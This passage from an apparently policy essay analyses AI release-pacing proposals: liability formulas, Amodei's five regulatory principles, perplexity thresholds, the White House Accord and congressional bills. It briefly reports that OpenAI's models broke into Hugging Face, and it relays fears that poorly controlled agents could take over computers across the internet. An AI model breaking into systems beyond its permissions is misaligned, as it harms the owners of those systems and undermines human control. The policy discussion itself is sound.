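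In the earlier example, with a three-month delay, finishing first at 0.57 years and following each earn 0.22, down from 0.23, so the race still ends at 0.57 years. Qi predicts that a company would finish at 0.32 years instead, but its quality would then be only 0.27. It would earn 0.15 by going first and 0.22 by letting its rival go first, so it has no reason to hurry.

A common delay therefore releases a product of the same quality three months later. That is an improvement if the product does more harm than good, and a loss otherwise. The model also leaves out the main purpose of a review, which is to find faults while the product is frozen.

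Qi's warning does apply to a company aiming at a fixed date. If a toy must be in the shops by 1 December and the rules add a three-month review, the maker has to finish it by 1 September and loses three months of development time. AI companies that time releases for a conference, or have promised investors a date, are in the same position.

Qi adds that a delay would improve quality if companies could keep working on the product while they waited. But a company could then start the waiting period with a half-finished model and still release on the date it wanted. The rule would make a difference only if the wait were longer than the race. With a one-year wait, for example, both products would come out together after a year, with a quality of 0.63.

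A delay that binds only one company takes some pressure off the other. Suppose Company A must wait three months and Company B need not. A has no reason to go first with a model finished before 0.57 years, so it will not release before 0.82 years. B knows this and can keep improving its product until just before then, when its quality is 0.56 instead of 0.43. Grok 4.5 came out the day before GPT-5.6, which fits this argument, but launches were so frequent that summer that the timing is weak evidence.

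Since August 2023, China has required generative AI services to pass a security assessment before they reach the public, and Qi reports thousands of approved filings by October 2025. The rule has not kept launches apart, as the burst of Chinese models in September 2026 showed. Nobody seems to have compared the quality of models before and after the rule.

### Making companies pay

Liability works on the same incentive as Qi's tax but charges a company only after something goes wrong. Choi and colleagues work out how large the bill should be. If D is the harm to society and C is what customers gain for each pound of the company's profit, the right liability is

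L = D / (1 + C)

Suppose a disaster would do £900 million of harm and customers gain 50p for each pound of the company's profit. The company then receives two-thirds of the total benefit, so it should owe two-thirds of the harm, or £600 million. If it had to pay for all the harm, it would be too cautious about releasing useful products.

With this liability, the best outcome for the two companies together is also the best for society, but each may still launch early for fear that the other will, as in the earlier example with a liability of 500. Choi and colleagues conclude that other policies are needed alongside liability. In that example, a liability above 560 would end the race, because each company would do better to wait whatever its rival does.

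But a court cannot collect more than a company owns, so if a disaster would already bankrupt a company, liability gives it no further reason to prevent a bigger one. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) calls this the "judgment proof" problem and uses the estimated $16 trillion that Covid-19 cost the United States as a measure of what a catastrophe might cost. That is about nine times what Anthropic was worth after its first day of trading.

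Amodei wants both liability and regulation. In a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he argues that obeying AI laws should not protect a company from lawsuits, and that liability alone cannot ensure safety. Representative Ro Khanna wants civil liability and criminal penalties, according to The Tribune's *It doesn't go nearly far enough* (2026). Criminal penalties could partly solve the bankruptcy problem if they applied to managers, who can go to prison even if their company has little money left.

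Choi and colleagues also suggest reducing the reward for going first. Governments could support open-weight models, which give customers alternatives to the leader's product, and could give academics more computing power, which might lead to more varied designs with fewer shared faults. Qi argues, however, that when a company that is behind releases an open model, the leader hurries to earn what it can before free alternatives arrive. Both arguments are theoretical. An open-weight model also cannot be withdrawn once it is released. Where such measures fall short, Choi and colleagues favour direct rules based on risk, such as the EU's AI Act.

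### Pacing the whole industry

In March 2023 an open letter from the Future of Life Institute called for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. It had 33,707 signatures by September 2024, but the leading companies did not pause. Amodei (2026) says in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a pause made little sense then because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. He thinks today's models would teach them a lot, and that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

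Two events changed Amodei's mind about the speed of AI development. AI had begun to speed up the building of better AI, and OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents, just as badly controlled, could take over computers across the internet. Under his three-step September plan, companies would give outside evaluators access similar to employees', companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would seek agreements with authoritarian states.

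He followed it on 30 November with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which proposes five principles for legislation. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) sets them out.

1. Companies must assess risks before they start training a new frontier model or using it internally, as well as before release, and must disclose serious incidents.

2. The government or approved outsiders test and audit models, and officials can block training, internal use or release if the risk is unacceptable.

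3. Independent evaluators work inside the companies.

4. A much more capable model has to wait 60 to 90 days before the company uses it to improve the next generation, and officials can extend the wait.

5. Models that reach set levels of ability must meet matching safety and security standards, or officials can stop their training or deployment.

Most of these principles apply to what happens inside a company, where delaying a release gives no protection. Anthropic has begun to follow some of them voluntarily. It moved the start of its next model's main training run from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, and will wait longer if its safety work isn't ready. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports that the company has also paused general releases of new frontier models, and that it found and fixed more than 18,000 security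 issues during the delay.

Anthropic's waiting period is 14 days, less than a quarter of the shortest one Amodei recommends for everyone. If each model could start work on its successor at once and took 90 days to build it, a 14-day wait would stretch each round to 104 days, and a 90-day wait would double it to 180. The real effect would be smaller, because staff could keep working with the previous model during the wait. Amodei says the period may grow, and that even a short one stops a new model from starting on the next generation immediately.

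OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argues that AI should not get too far ahead of human ability, and that developers should pass each ability threshold only after showing that their safeguards are good enough. To pass the first, a company would mainly have to show that people can monitor what its model is doing. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, did not specify where that threshold should be, according to Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki*.

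The suggested yardstick is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gave the N words that actually came next the probabilities p₁ to p_N, its perplexity on that text is

(1 / (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N))^(1/N)

A model that always gives the right word a one-in-four chance has a perplexity of 4, and one that always gives it a one-in-two chance has a perplexity of 2. Lower perplexity is better, so a limit on ability would set a minimum perplexity. Companies could compare their figures only if they all tested on the same text and none of them had trained on it.

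Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December in *Measuring Model Capabilities for Pacing the Frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks. Such training can make a model far better at hacking or programming without making it better at predicting text. OpenAI's partial answer is that it wants to use perplexity "alongside other evaluations". But if the other evaluations have to detect most of the growth in ability, it isn't clear how much perplexity adds.

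Qi finds that promises to wait hold up only if others can observe a breach and punish it. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models companies that can see a rival's new ability only after a lag, and finds that a longer lag makes breaking a pacing agreement more tempting. Delaying public releases could therefore weaken such an agreement by letting a company hide a fast-improving model for longer.

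The embedded evaluators are meant to solve this. Mowshowitz welcomes them but notes that companies have not given them full employee access, to protect their trade secrets. He also worries that a determined company could game the required risk reports.

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mint reports that Trump called it "morally binding", meaning that no court can enforce it. OpenAI launched GPT-6.1 Sol the same day, and Google launched Gemini 4 Argon the next. The accord did not space out these launches, but both must have been ready before it was signed, so they are not evidence that the companies broke it.

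### Bills before Congress

WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) describes several bills that members of Congress had proposed by mid-September 2026. Transformer's *The Strongest AI Bills Yet* (December 2026) covers two newer proposals and a revised version of the Frontier Act. None of these bills had become law by 4 December.

| Proposal | Backers | What it would do | Likely effect on launches |
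|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Act | Jay Obernolte (Republican) and Lori Trahan (Democrat), later revised by Trahan | Set up a regulator that can block dangerous models, without binding federal safety standards | Small, unless officials block a model |
| MONITOR Act | Adam Schiff (Democrat) | Require approval before the release of an advanced model | Every such release waits for an official decision |
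| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Includes one Republican | Put government evaluators inside companies and let officials limit how fast abilities grow | Slower progress, and so probably fewer major launches |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Ted Lieu (Democrat) and Nathaniel Moran (Republican) | Make companies keep a way to shut their systems down | None directly, though it makes a bad launch easier to reverse |
| Ban on superintelligence | Bernie Sanders (independent) and Greg Casar (Democrat) | Permanently ban AI that matches or exceeds human abilities | Ends launches above the line |

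The MONITOR Act comes closest to the drug regulator's role, and it would have the same weakness if officials worked to a deadline. Launches could also bunch if the agency tended to clear pending applications before the holidays. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for harm that their models' unintended actions do to third parties, which would cover a break-in like the one at Hugging Face.

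### Objections to pacing

Agreements to slow down could break competition law. American antitrust law treats an agreement between competitors to hold back products much like an agreement to fix prices. Amodei concedes that some forms of coordination are "legally challenging" without government support. A law that sets the same rule for everyone avoids the problem, because companies don't have to make an agreement.

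There is also a deeper conflict between competition policy and safety. UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes a model, co-written by the political scientist Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, in which the race becomes riskier as more companies join, as it does in Qi's model. Having few companies doesn't make the race safe, however, since General Electric and Westinghouse fought a ruinous price war between just the two of them.

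The most common objection to slowing down is that China would not. Amodei opposes a full pause because authoritarian states might then build the most powerful AI first, and he wants the United States to keep restricting exports of advanced chips to China. Mowshowitz thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei allows. Whether the United States would lose that lead depends on how long the slowdown lasts. China's best models are some months behind, so a six-week delay would use up only part of the lead, while the extra year or two that Amodei hopes for could use up all of it. A longer slowdown would need an agreement that both sides can check. So far, the two governments have agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, according to a note in Amodei's November essay.

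Critics also suspect the companies' motives. Amodei published his first essay about two months before Anthropic sold shares to the public, and his second 11 days after the sale. Blaze Media argues that large companies can bear the cost of regulation more easily than new competitors. Trump, by contrast, asked on 14 September why the leaders of an industry would call for rules that could "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". He also called the idea that AI would destroy the world a "hoax", two weeks before he signed the accord.

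Neither suspicion settles whether the rules would work, but giving something up is better evidence of sincerity than writing an essay. Anthropic gave up at least six weeks on its next model, and OpenAI paused its most capable models in September, though both remained free to change course. The November essay also helped Anthropic's image as a business. According to Mynavi News, shares in the software companies Salesforce, Adobe and Workday fell after Amodei wrote that Claude was helping Anthropic replace outside software with its own.

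Other critics think the companies should not be setting the pace. Khanna compared AI executives to priests who speak Latin to keep everyone else uninformed. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Casar, whose bill would ban AI too powerful to control, responded to Amodei's second essay by writing "Blog posts are nice. Laws are better". Blaze Media, by contrast, worries that governments, including foreign ones, would gain control over what AI systems may output.

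OpenAI and Anthropic both accept that society should decide. In practice that means legislatures, which work slowly. House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September that Congress could not rush AI legislation. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take 18 months to come into force. If Congress passed it in January 2027 and companies kept up the pace of early 2026, they would launch nearly 70 more flagship models before most of the act took effect in July 2028.
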